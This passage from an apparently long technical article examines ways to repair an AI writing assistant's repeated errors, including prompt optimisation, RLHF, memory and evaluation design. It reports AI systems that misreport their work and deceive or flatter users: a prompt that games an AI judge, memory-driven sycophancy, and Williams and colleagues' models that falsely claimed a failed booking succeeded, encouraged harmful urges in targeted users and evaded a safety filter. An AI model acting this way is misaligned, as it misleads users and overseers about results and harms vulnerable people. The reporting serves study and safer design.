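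Other tests of GEPA had mixed results. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that it raised a DeepSeek model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent. The new prompt told the model to give only the final answer, in the expected format, so some of the gain came from turning near misses into exact matches. In *p1* (2026), which proposes a rival method, GEPA barely improved on the base model in reasoning tasks, and its prompts overfitted to details of the training examples. Wahi cites a third comparison, by Chang and Chen, where a simpler search over prompts was competitive and GRPO was better on some tasks.

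Optimised prompts can also overfit. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded a coding agent's prompt from 5 lines to 195, some of which contained file paths and error messages from particular test tasks. A developer can read such a prompt and delete those lines, but reading it doesn't reveal every effect. For example, *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) used GEPA to improve a small model at noughts and crosses. The model won more, but its 200 games against one opponent followed only six different paths, down from 96 before optimisation.

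Changing a prompt can also raise a faulty score without improving the system. Wahi reports a case from earlier work in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for a system's reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The system had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored favourably, but it was no more precise at finding defects.

The method closest to user corrections may be *PrefPO* (2026), which improves prompts using preferences between pairs of outputs. It averaged 0.875 over nine tasks, compared with 0.870 for GEPA, so using comparisons worked about as well on these tasks. None of these studies shows that an optimised prompt satisfies a real user better than RLHF. They mostly test performance on tasks with a right answer, whereas the manager's corrections are largely about taste.

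### A habit that spread through training

One fault in ChatGPT involved both kinds of method. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. Use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1, and users noticed another increase with GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, created by a system prompt with instructions to use playful language. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response mentioned goblins at almost 80 times the rate of other responses. The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward for sounding nerdy, and in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the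 same problem.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. As training progressed, researchers tracked the habit with and without the prompt, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. They were still much rarer without the prompt, but the reward had changed behaviour in conversations it wasn't meant to affect.

Later training probably strengthened the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many of these creatures in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. In the GPT-4o episode of 2025, a reward also produced an unwanted style that reached users generally. OpenAI could restore the previous model in that case, whereas the goblin habit had already passed to a new one.

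OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 without retraining. For later models, it removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and told the model not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

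OpenAI says it added the instruction to mitigate the habit but doesn't report how well it worked. PC Gamer mentions one user who still saw goblins after an update meant to curb them, which is thin evidence either way. The instruction was quick to add, and it is easy to undo because OpenAI published a short command that removes it. But it left the tendency in the weights, and every product built on GPT-5.5 would need its own version of the instruction. Only the changes to training dealt with the cause, and those could only take effect in a later model.

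### What RLHF adds and what it risks

RLHF can change how a model responds to every prompt, including requests that no rule mentions and no stored example resembles. Once training ends, the new behaviour needs no extra instructions, searches or drafts. If best-of-n samples 16 drafts per request, 15 are extra, so after 1,600 requests it has generated 24,000 extra drafts, as many as GRPO used in one of Agrawal and colleagues' training runs. The manager would take 160 working days to make that many requests, while fifty managers would take a little over three. This comparison counts only generated text. Training also requires feedback, weight updates and tests before release, so the real break-even point comes later, but the difference in time shows why a company with many users may prefer to train when a single user wouldn't.

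The same breadth makes the effects of full RLHF hard to confine. OpenAI used the Nerdy prompt to mark exactly where it wanted the playful style, but the habit spread elsewhere. A badly worded rule can also apply too broadly, but the developer can find and narrow it the same day.

Repeated training may also make it harder for a model to learn new tasks. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then tried to teach it to check claims. Its accuracy on the new task fell to almost zero within 40 steps and stayed there. A model trained first on physics did learn the new task, reaching 19.9 per cent accuracy, so the collapse is not inevitable. In both cases, the model learned the second task better when the first stage had combined weight changes with optimised prompts. At equal accuracy, the combined method also kept the model closer to the original, with up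 to 70 per cent less KL divergence. For a company that retrains on new corrections every few months, this is a reason to keep the manager's word limits and other local conventions in text, and to use training for faults that affect many users and that instructions have failed to fix.

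## Overfitting to one user

Storing the manager's preferences as text stops them from affecting other people, but her own assistant can still overfit to her. It might treat a chance pattern in a few edits as her taste, keep applying a preference after she has dropped it, or learn to tell her what she likes to hear. Collecting more corrections protects well against chance patterns but does little about outdated preferences, and it can make flattery worse.

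### How little a perfect fit proves

Suppose the assistant scores drafts on ten features, and the developer finds weights that reproduce all ten of the manager's logged choices. This looks like success, but such weights would exist even if she had chosen by tossing a coin. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 explains why. With m comparisons there are 2^m possible patterns of choices, and a linear score with d features can reproduce this many of them:

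C(m, d) = 2 × [ (m−1 choose 0) + (m−1 choose 1) + … + (m−1 choose d−1) ]

The comparisons must be in general position, meaning the feature differences of any d of them are linearly independent. The proof adds one comparison at a time. If some weights that fit the existing choices leave the new pair tied, a tiny change to the weights can break the tie either way, so both new choices are possible; otherwise only one is. Requiring a tie removes one dimension, so C(m + 1, d) = C(m, d) + C(m, d − 1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

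Dividing by 2^m gives the share of coin-flip patterns that a linear score can fit without a single error.

| Comparisons | 3 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 50% |
| 30 | under 0.01% | 3% |
| 40 | under 0.01% | 0.05% |

The share is always one half when there are twice as many comparisons as features, so a perfect fit is weak evidence until the log has many more comparisons than that. The earlier ranking example used three weights for two corrections, which was more than enough to fit both. A score with a separate weight for each of an embedding's 4,096 numbers could fit any 4,096 choices. A developer who tries 30 features and keeps the three that fit best should count all 30, because trying more features makes a chance fit more likely.

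The manager's choices aren't coin flips, so weights fitted to ten of them may still be partly right. To limit the damage from the part that is wrong, the developer can start from what most users prefer and let her corrections move the estimate gradually. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

estimate = w × her average + (1 − w) × population average, where w = m/(m + k)

The constant k is the variance of one user's edits around her own average, s², divided by the variance of users' true averages around the population's, t². This value minimises the expected squared error, w²s²/m + (1 − w)²t². The first term is the error from noise in her edits, and the second is the error from treating her like everyone else.

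Suppose the length one manager prefers varies from email to email with a standard deviation of 45 words, while managers' averages differ with a standard deviation of 10. Then k, the ratio of the two variances, is 2,025/100, or about 20. After ten edits, the weight on her edits is 10/(10 + 20), or one third. If her edited emails average 90 words and other managers' average 120, the assistant should aim for 110 words. With the same averages, it should aim for 100 after 40 edits and 93 after 180.

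Shrinkage works against people with unusual tastes, since the assistant needs many edits before it adapts to them. It should therefore apply only to preferences that the assistant infers. If the manager writes "under 100 words from now on", averaging that limit with other people's habits would disobey her. The right k also differs between preferences. Managers may vary widely in how warm they like their emails, which makes k small, but hardly at all in wanting the recipient's name spelled correctly, which makes k large.

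### Preferences that change

Shrinkage assumes the manager's preferences are fixed and treats her edits as noisy measurements of them. If she trims every email to 90 words during a busy quarter and later wants 150 again, much of the log reflects a preference she no longer has. After 180 edits averaging 90 words and 20 averaging 150, the overall average is only 96. A preference can also be current but apply only to one recipient or one kind of text.

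*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well assistants with long-term memory handle such cases. Each test item places a user's preferences in a simulated conversation and then asks a question without indicating which of them still apply. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one of the five tasks, in which the user has updated or reversed a preference. Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem are three of the seven memory systems in the study.

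| What the model can draw on | Correct answers (%) | Answers that follow the old preference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 77.7 | 16.3 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 78.3 | 22.0 |
| A-Mem | 73.4 | 23.8 |
| Mem0 | 56.9 | 41.4 |
| LightMem | 51.4 | 48.6 |

The researchers looked for the causes using a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. LightMem retrieved only the old preference in 71 per cent of cases, so the model had no information about the change. A-Mem retrieved both versions almost every time, but the model answered only 24 per cent of those questions correctly. With Mem0, accuracy was 53 per cent when only the new preference was retrieved and 26 per cent when both were. Retrieving the new preference is therefore not enough if the old one is retrieved with it, at least for a model this small.

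Another task tests whether the model applies a user's preference too broadly, for example by letting a taste for concise writing override the requirements for a detailed team report. Mem0 reduced DeepSeek's accuracy on this task from 79 to 28 per cent, but the share of answers that wrongly followed the stored preference rose only from 17 to 21 per cent, so most of the added errors must have another cause. Mem0 probably failed to supply the new task's requirements, which the full conversation would have contained.

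### Corrections that reward agreement

A recent, sincere correction can still make the assistant less useful if it gets a fact wrong. Suppose the manager insists that a supplier's contract gives her 60 days to pay when it gives her 30. If the assistant stores her claim and repeats it in next month's email, she will be pleased until the supplier complains that the payment terms are wrong.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, built a benchmark called MIST to test whether memory encourages this kind of sycophancy. They took 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas on which people largely agree. For each one, a language model played a user who held a plausible misconception and discussed it with an assistant. A memory system processed the conversation, and the researchers put the original question to a model with access to the stored memories.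 They measured sycophancy as the share of questions that the model answered correctly without any history but answered with the user's wrong answer when it had that history. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model can draw on | Science and medicine (%) | Moral dilemmas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |
| MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |

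The effect on moral dilemmas was large and appeared in all five models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6 per cent with the full conversation to 40.2 per cent with Mem0. On scientific questions the increase was only two or three percentage points, so the risk seems greatest where a user's opinion could be mistaken for a relevant consideration.

To find the cause, Bensal and colleagues varied the stored text and the surrounding prompt separately. With the same minimal prompt, replacing the conversation with extracted memories raised sycophancy on moral dilemmas from 12.6 to 27.7 per cent. Extraction reduces a conversation to a few short statements about the user that can preserve the misconception but lose the assistant's objection to it. Mem0's rate barely fell, from 43.7 to 42.1 per cent, when the assistant in the conversation had pushed back instead of supporting the user. Zep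 stores more of what the assistant said, and its rate fell from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9 per cent.

Summaries of various lengths produced about half as much sycophancy as extracted memories, with no consistent effect of length, so shortening the conversation did not in itself cause the problem. When the user had been right, memory led models that originally got a moral dilemma wrong to switch to the correct answer in most cases. This suggests that models give stored statements a lot of weight whether or not the statements are true.

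Xiang and colleagues' benchmark suggests that extraction may not be the whole explanation. On their objective questions, DeepSeek followed the user's misleading cue 18.7 per cent of the time with no memory, 32.5 per cent with Mem0 and 32.7 per cent with the full conversation, so extraction did not raise the rate above that of the full conversation. However, the two studies used different models, and the cues in Xiang and colleagues' test were often matters of familiarity or habit. An assistant would have had less reason to challenge such cues in the original conversation, so there may have been no objection for extraction to lose.

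*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with an average of ten stored memories in the system prompt. Of the 500 items, 200 tested for sycophancy with a neutral question that touched on a belief or self-image recorded in memory. In another 200, memories from one part of the user's life were irrelevant to a question about another. The remaining 100 required the model to use a memory. The median failure rate was 97 per cent on the sycophancy items and 53 per cent on the irrelevant-memory items.

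These rates overstate how often an ordinary user would see a failure. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted an item as failed if any one of three answers was bad. If every item carried the same risk, failure rates of 97 and 53 per cent would mean that about 69 and 22 per cent of single answers were bad. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates for sycophancy (59 per cent) and irrelevant memories (4 per cent), but it failed to use a helpful memory properly in 23 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to do so in only 2 per cent, but its sycophancy rate was 87.5 per cent.

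Memory can also make answers tiresome. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has 1,700 test questions for 20 user profiles. Besides sycophancy, it measures whether assistants mention irrelevant personal details and whether they give nearly the same answer to different questions. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26 to 61 per cent compared with the same model without memory. Part of that drop is inevitable, because a model without memory has no personal details to mention.

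The more elaborate memory systems tended to do worse on OP-Bench. With GPT-4o-mini, MemOS scored 42, compared with 56 for simple retrieval, although it correctly answered 78 per cent of questions in a separate recall test and retrieval answered 49 per cent. Hu and colleagues found that the systems returned memories even when none was relevant, and that models gave each memory token more than twice as much attention as each question token. For example, a condolence letter drafted for the manager could mention her fondness for brevity.

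None of these benchmarks tracks real users over time, and most of their stored memories are opinions and personal facts. An assistant that remembers only how the manager likes her emails laid out has much less opportunity to flatter her than one that remembers her beliefs.

### Why pooling users does not remove the problem

Averaging over many users reduces random error but preserves any bias they share. If most people give a thumbs-up more readily to answers that agree with them, the average of a million ratings will still favor those answers.

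GPT-4o became more sycophantic after an April 2025 update that added users' clicks to the reward. On 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second account, on 2 May, it said that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, may have combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

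The tests before release also relied partly on users' approval. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. Two days after the rollout finished, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. The full rollback began the next day and took about 24 hours. OpenAI later committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good.

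In an experiment the previous year, the same kind of signal had produced much worse behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see the tool, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, and the model learned to encourage the urges of users who rated encouragement highly.

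The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, even when those descriptions didn't call them gullible, and behaved properly with everyone else. Pooling offers little protection here, because a shared model can use cues about each user to adjust its behaviour. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with a separate adapter for each user.

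The models were small, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. The simulated users also rewarded harmful answers more predictably than real users might. But the result doesn't require many users who reward harmful answers, and Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

Later evidence from a deployed product supports the concern about the signal, but not the concern about more extreme behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models trained to predict whether a user will continue a conversation or click thumbs-up. Their scores agreed well with those of an ordinary reward model, but the team found them unsuitable as direct training targets. Users often clicked thumbs-up while exchanging thanks and good wishes at the end of a conversation, so the predictor learned to score flattery highly. They seldom clicked it for clarifying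 questions, so the predictor scored long answers higher. At Cursor, by contrast, a loophole had made the reward for clarifying questions too high. After a failed experiment, the CharacterFlywheel team used the predictors only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers.

### What averaging does to minorities

Pooled RLHF can also err in the opposite direction, fitting the majority so closely that it serves other users badly. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of a group of annotators in which 60 per cent prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful caveats.

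RLHF can make a model favour one style more strongly than its annotators do. Suppose annotators prefer direct answers by 60 to 40, and the original model gives direct answers half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 60–40 split corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With the KL penalty β at 1, the optimal model gives direct answers 60 per cent of the time. The share rises to 69 per cent with β at 0.5 and 98 per cent with β at 0.1. At 0.1, optimisation almost eliminates the style that two in five annotators wanted, although every annotator's choice counted equally.

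It is also common for a user to hold a minority preference. If people split 60–40 on three unrelated preferences, such as formality, detail and directness, only 22 per cent are in the majority on all three. A model that follows the majority each time therefore gets at least one preference wrong for the other 78 per cent. This arithmetic underlies Gârbacea's claim that aggregated training serves an average user who resembles no real person.

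Gârbacea proposes instead that each user adapt the model within safety limits that apply to everyone. The paper cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks, and argues that users with unusual preferences can benefit without disadvantaging others. That seems right for length or tone, where the manager's short emails don't affect a colleague who likes long ones. But the memory benchmarks show that adaptation can make the model less accurate for the user it adapts to. Gârbacea acknowledges this risk, along with manipulation and filter bubbles, but this is a position paper and doesn't test whether the proposed limits would work.

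### Safeguards

The bluntest safeguard is to show the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues included only memories whose cosine similarity to the question was above a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60 per cent cut failures caused by irrelevant memories from 50 per cent to zero and sycophancy failures from 88 to 14 per cent. It also raised the failure rate on questions that needed a memory from 20 to 97 per cent, so the assistant had effectively stopped personalising. A gentler method, using a language model to choose the memories, cut irrelevant-memory failures to 31 per cent but left sycophancy almost unchanged, because a user's mistaken belief about a topic is usually relevant to that topic.

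**Limits that corrections cannot change.** The manager should be able to change the length, tone and order of her emails, but her edits should never teach the assistant to invent a sales figure or disclose a colleague's medical leave. These limits have to be separate from the score that her corrections adjust. In GPT-4o, the main reward signal had restrained sycophancy, but other signals diluted it. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and approval a weight of 0.2. A flattering answer that loses one point of accuracy but gains five of approval still scores 0.2 higher overall. If the system first discards any answer below a fixed standard of accuracy, approval can only affect the choice among the rest.

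The evidence for such filters is mixed. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced harmful behaviour. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was worse at detecting. Adding ordinary safety data, even as three quarters of the training set, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. A filter on a frozen model's answers should be harder to evade, because the model can't learn to get past it through training, but these experiments didn't test that.

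The log should store "prefers short emails" as a preference and "payment is due in 60 days" as an unverified claim. It should record any objection from the assistant alongside the claim, and the source that would settle it. Bensal and colleagues tested simpler versions of this idea on Mem0, using GPT-5.2. The last column gives accuracy on a separate test of remembering long conversations.

| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy, moral dilemmas (%) | Recall (%) |
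|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 73.6 |
| A warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5 | 72.6 |
| The assistant's replies included in extraction | 20.3 | 75.2 |
| A summary of both sides in place of extracted memories | 12.8 | 75.7 |

Changing what the system stores worked better than warning the model about it, but neither of the two better methods is ready for use. In one, the researchers got Mem0 to include the assistant's replies by labelling them as the user's, so it often recorded the misconception and its correction as one confused opinion. The other used summaries, which had no way of replacing outdated claims, so these would build up over a long history.

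Warnings can also suppress legitimate preferences. Xiang and colleagues found that an instruction to use memory cautiously raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 31.6 points when the full conversation contained evidence against the user's preference, but lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks that required personalisation. Asking the model "Are you sure?" made results worse on average in all four set-ups. A more specific instruction may work better. In PersistBench, the prompt optimiser GEPA produced an instruction to judge each memory's relevance and never treat the user's beliefs as established fact. This balanced safety and usefulness better than an instruction to ignore memories by default.

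The evidence for **expiry dates** is indirect. Qwen3-8B answered correctly about twice as often when Mem0 returned only the new preference as when it returned both the old and new ones. This suggests that removing old entries would help, although the two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty. For a numerical preference, the developer can instead reduce the weight of each edit as newer ones arrive. If the weight halves every 20 edits, the manager's 20 recent emails of 150 words move the estimate from 90 to 120, compared with 96 for the plain average. However, the estimate stays noisier because it never draws on more than the equivalent of about 58 edits, however long the log is.

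Deleting entries on a fixed date can remove a preference that the manager still holds, so she has to repeat the correction. The assistant could instead ask her whether an entry still applies when it expires. Asking would complement retiring rules after a model upgrade, which removes instructions the model no longer needs but not preferences the user has outgrown.

The manager should be able to see which memory entries influenced a draft, and to edit or delete them. This is practical for text memories because there can be little to read. In MIST's moral dilemmas, Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 memories and 47 tokens per question. The manager can't do this with an adapter or a list of embedding weights unless the developer also keeps a readable record of the corrections behind them. Sycophancy fell sharply when users withdrew a mistaken claim, which suggests that explicit retractions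 work, though users in that test made them in conversation rather than by editing a stored list.

Inspection is best at catching errors the manager can recognise, such as a 100-word limit she meant for only one supplier or a preference from last year. It is much weaker against sycophancy. If she wrongly believes the contract gives her 60 days to pay, an entry recording 60 days will look correct to her, and only checking the contract will reveal the mistake.

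## Choosing a method and testing the repair

When the manager keeps making the same correction, a developer can usually find the right method by running a few short experiments on the request that went wrong. Published comparisons can't show in advance which method will work. *Automated Instruction Revision (AIR)* (2026) compared prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning on varied tasks and concluded that the best choice depends on the task. It makes sense to start with the experiment that takes the least effort and stop when one works.

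### A diagnostic order

Several complaints may have the same cause, so the developer should first group similar complaints in the log. Software can help. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) describes a system that runs a prompt on a set of examples, diagnoses each failure and groups the diagnoses by recurring topic before revising the prompt. The developer then takes a request that produced the error and checks the model's full input for missing or contradictory instructions.

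To test whether stating the requirement in the input fixes the fault, the developer adds "keep the email under 100 words" to the saved request and generates new drafts. One clean draft is weak evidence, because an error that affects 20 per cent of drafts will be absent from a single draft 80 per cent of the time. It takes 14 clean drafts in a row to bring the probability of such a run occurring by chance below 5 per cent (0.8^14 ≈ 0.04). If the fault disappears, the developer writes the rule. If nobody can put the requirement into words, a few of the manager's edited emails can be used in its place, and retrieval is the method to use.

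If the model still gets it wrong, the developer generates 64 drafts and asks someone to mark the good ones. If 11 or more are good, re-ranking is practical, because a pool of 16 drafts would contain at least one good one about 95 per cent of the time. A single good draft suggests a rate of 1.6 per cent, and the developer would need 191 drafts per email for the same chance of getting a good one. If only a few drafts are good, they are more useful as training examples than for re-ranking. If none are good, the model may still be able to write one, since the true rate could still be as high as 4.6 per cent.

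A score must also distinguish the drafts the user marked from the others. General reward models did this poorly when Ma and colleagues tested them on individual users' styles.

If the model produces no good draft, it may lack a fact, a skill or the right disposition, and there is a separate test for each.

- The developer pastes the relevant document into the input. If the error disappears, the model lacked a fact, and the system should retrieve the document or look the answer up with a tool.
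- If the model has every fact and a worked example but still fails, it lacks a skill. An adapter trained on good answers may supply it, as may a stronger model.
- If the model answers a neutral question correctly but changes its answer when the manager states her opinion, the problem is its disposition. That calls for full training, because the same tendency will affect requests that no rule anticipates.

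Sampling should not be used to correct errors of fact. One of 64 guesses at a price may be right, but picking it out requires the price list, and the system could instead give the model that list before it answers.

*Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) supports the distinction between facts and skills. It trained one adapter per task on other people's records, then compared this with an untrained model given four retrieved records of the user's own. The adapter did better on six of seven tasks, raising accuracy on film tagging from 27.8 to 46.8 per cent. Retrieval was slightly better at identifying which of two papers a user had cited, where the only clue was the user's past work. Combining the two gave the best result on all seven tasks and raised accuracy on the citation task to 71.6 per cent, from 53.6 with the adapter alone. The adapter probably taught the model the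 task, while retrieval supplied information about the user.

### Two questions that override cost

By trying the methods in this order, the developer finds the repair that takes the least work and still fixes the saved request. Before adopting it, the developer should consider how many users share the complaint and how bad a single failure would be.

Instructions and selection leave the model's underlying tendency in place. Suppose 20 requests a day contain a mistaken claim about a contract, and the assistant accepts the claim in 5 per cent of them. An instruction that cuts this to 0.5 per cent reduces the failures from one a day to one every ten days. That would be an excellent result if the fault were unwanted exclamation marks, but it could be unacceptable for errors in payment terms. Training can weaken the tendency, but it won't eliminate failures either. Where one failure would be serious,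 a program should compare the draft with the contract, or a person should approve it, whichever method the developer chooses.

If 35 of a company's 40 employees delete the same phrase, the fault probably lies in the model's general behaviour, and training becomes worth its cost. A complaint from one employee doesn't belong in shared training, even if she makes it daily. A company that rents a closed model usually can't run full RLHF itself, so it would report a widespread fault to the supplier or change models.

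### Working through 200 corrections

An invented log from the manager's company, where 40 people use the assistant, contains 200 corrections from one month: 90 about style, 50 about house policy, 30 about wrong facts, 20 about failed reasoning and 10 about undue agreement. The table shows which method the experiments might support for each type.

| Correction | Rule | Past emails | Re-ranking | Document or tool | Adapter | Full training |
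|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style (90) | 60 | 12 | 18 | – | – | – |
| House policy (50) | 50 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Wrong facts (30) | – | – | – | 26 | 4 | – |
| Failed reasoning (20) | 6 | – | 8 | – | 6 | – |
| Undue agreement (10) | – | – | – | – | – | 10 |
| Total (200) | 116 | 12 | 26 | 26 | 10 | 10 |

Sixty of the style faults disappear when the developer states the user's preference as a rule. In 12 cases, the user can say only that the draft "doesn't sound like me", and retrieving their past emails as examples works better. In the other 18, the model keeps breaking a stated limit, but enough of the 64 drafts obey it for re-ranking to work. The developer keeps each person's preferences in that person's settings.

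**House policy.** These 50 faults break house policies, such as the one against promising a delivery date before the warehouse confirms it. All of them disappear once the relevant policy is in the input. Many are repeats, so 15 shared rules might cover them. The developer should check these corrections against the policy, since a correction that many users make can still contradict it. Five of the faults involve discounts that need a director's approval, so a program also holds those emails back.

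Giving the model the right document fixes 26 of the 30 answers with wrong facts. In the other four, the price table it needs is already in its input, but it misreads the table because it lacks the skill to interpret one that complicated.

Telling the model to list every date before drawing a conclusion fixes six of the reasoning failures. Another eight involve delivery schedules. Re-ranking works for these because the model sometimes produces a correct schedule, and a program can check a schedule for clashes more easily than it can write one. The remaining six need an adapter or a stronger model.

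**Undue agreement.** The model answers all ten questions correctly when nobody states an opinion. An instruction to check the contract helps, but a single failure is serious enough that these cases still need training, with the instruction as a stopgap.

In this example, 180 corrections need no change to the weights. The other 20 may deserve more attention than their share of the total. Users have little reason to complain when the assistant accepts their mistaken claims, so ten reports of undue agreement probably represent many more cases.

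### What each method can and cannot fix

| Method | Can fix | Cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Conventions that someone can state, including house policy | A missing skill, or a taste nobody can describe |
| Retrieved corrections | Preferences that vary with the recipient or type of text | Requests unlike any in the store |
| Program check | Breaches that a program can detect | Poor tone or judgement |
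| Re-ranking | Requirements that the model meets in some drafts | Answers it almost never writes, or qualities the score can't recognise |
| Source document or tool | Missing or outdated facts | Misreading, or deference to the user's opinion |
| Steering vector | A general tone | Exceptions, or several separate preferences at once |
| Adapter | A narrow skill or a personal style, given enough examples | Facts that change often |
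| Editing a fact | One short factual answer | Most of the fact's consequences |
| Full RLHF | Tendencies that affect many users and requests | One person's taste, or an error that must never happen |

### Designing the test

A repair has worked if the error recurs less often on requests that the developer did not use to build it. For the company's log, the developer could build the repair from the first 150 corrections and test it on the last 50.

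A random split would make the repair look better than it is. If the manager corrects a supplier email on Monday and its follow-up on Tuesday, the split might put Tuesday's correction in the store and Monday's in the test. The assistant would then retrieve nearly the right answer from a correction that hadn't yet been made. A random split also hides changes in her preferences. Splitting by date solves most of this, provided that each email thread stays entirely in the store or entirely in the test. Zhou and colleagues kept whole tasks together for the same reason in their TellOnce experiments. Once the repair is ready, the developer freezes it, as they did, so that corrections made during the test can't improve it.

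**Recurrence** is the number of repeated errors divided by the number of requests where the error could have occurred. An email without a delivery date doesn't test the delivery rule, so it doesn't belong in the denominator. If the evidence doesn't show whether the assistant followed the rule, the developer should record "unknown", not a success.

The first draft gives the clearest evidence of whether stored feedback helps, because the user hasn't yet commented on it. On a set of coding tasks, TellOnce's stored feedback raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 1.6 points on the first attempt and by 5.4 after further conversation with a simulated user. The larger gain reflects both the stored feedback and the new help from that conversation.

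**Side effects.** Testing on unrelated tasks shows what else the repair has changed. *Learning from the Undesirable* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on LIMA, a small set of example answers, lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three mathematics tests from 60.5 to 52.4. Its average on four knowledge tests fell only from 74.0 to 73.7, so a developer who tested only knowledge would have missed the drop in mathematics. For a rule about short emails, the unrelated tasks should include a project summary that needs its full length.

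A test of the repair should compare the adapted system with the unadapted one on the same requests, using the same underlying model. If the models differ, improvements from a model upgrade could be mistaken for effects of the repair. The person judging the responses shouldn't know which version produced them.

A developer testing a repair tailored to one user should also test a repair made from everybody's corrections. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each person held blind conversations with four models. The table shows which first answer they preferred and how their ratings of whole conversations, from 0 to 100, compared.

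| Model | Chosen after the first answer (%) | Rating relative to the unadapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with a learned representation of each user | 31.8 | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5 | +4.3 |
| Unadapted | 22.0 | 0 |
| Given a description of the user in the prompt | 17.7 | −3.6 |

Pooled training produced about three quarters of the personalised model's gain in ratings. Comparing the personalised model only with the unadapted model would have made the whole gain appear to come from personalisation.

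Length explains part of these results, because users preferred longer answers and the trained models wrote more. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. Its prompts contained demographic details and sometimes a summary of the user's preferences, so the result is a reason for caution about vague profiles but little evidence about precise rules such as a word limit. Training also made the models more sycophantic, which users rewarded, so a test of user preference needs a separate check on accuracy.

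### How many cases a test needs

For two separate groups of requests, one per version, a standard approximation gives the number of cases in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the recurrence rates without and with the repair. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance (the power) of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 20 to 10 per cent, n is 7.84 × 0.25/0.01 = 196, or about 200 cases per arm.

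The last column assumes that the manager requests ten emails a day, split evenly between the two versions, and that the error could occur in any of them.

| Fall in recurrence | Cases per arm | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 10% | 17 | 4 |
| 50% to 25% | 55 | 11 |
| 20% to 10% | 196 | 40 |
| 20% to 15% | 902 | 181 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,313 | 463 |

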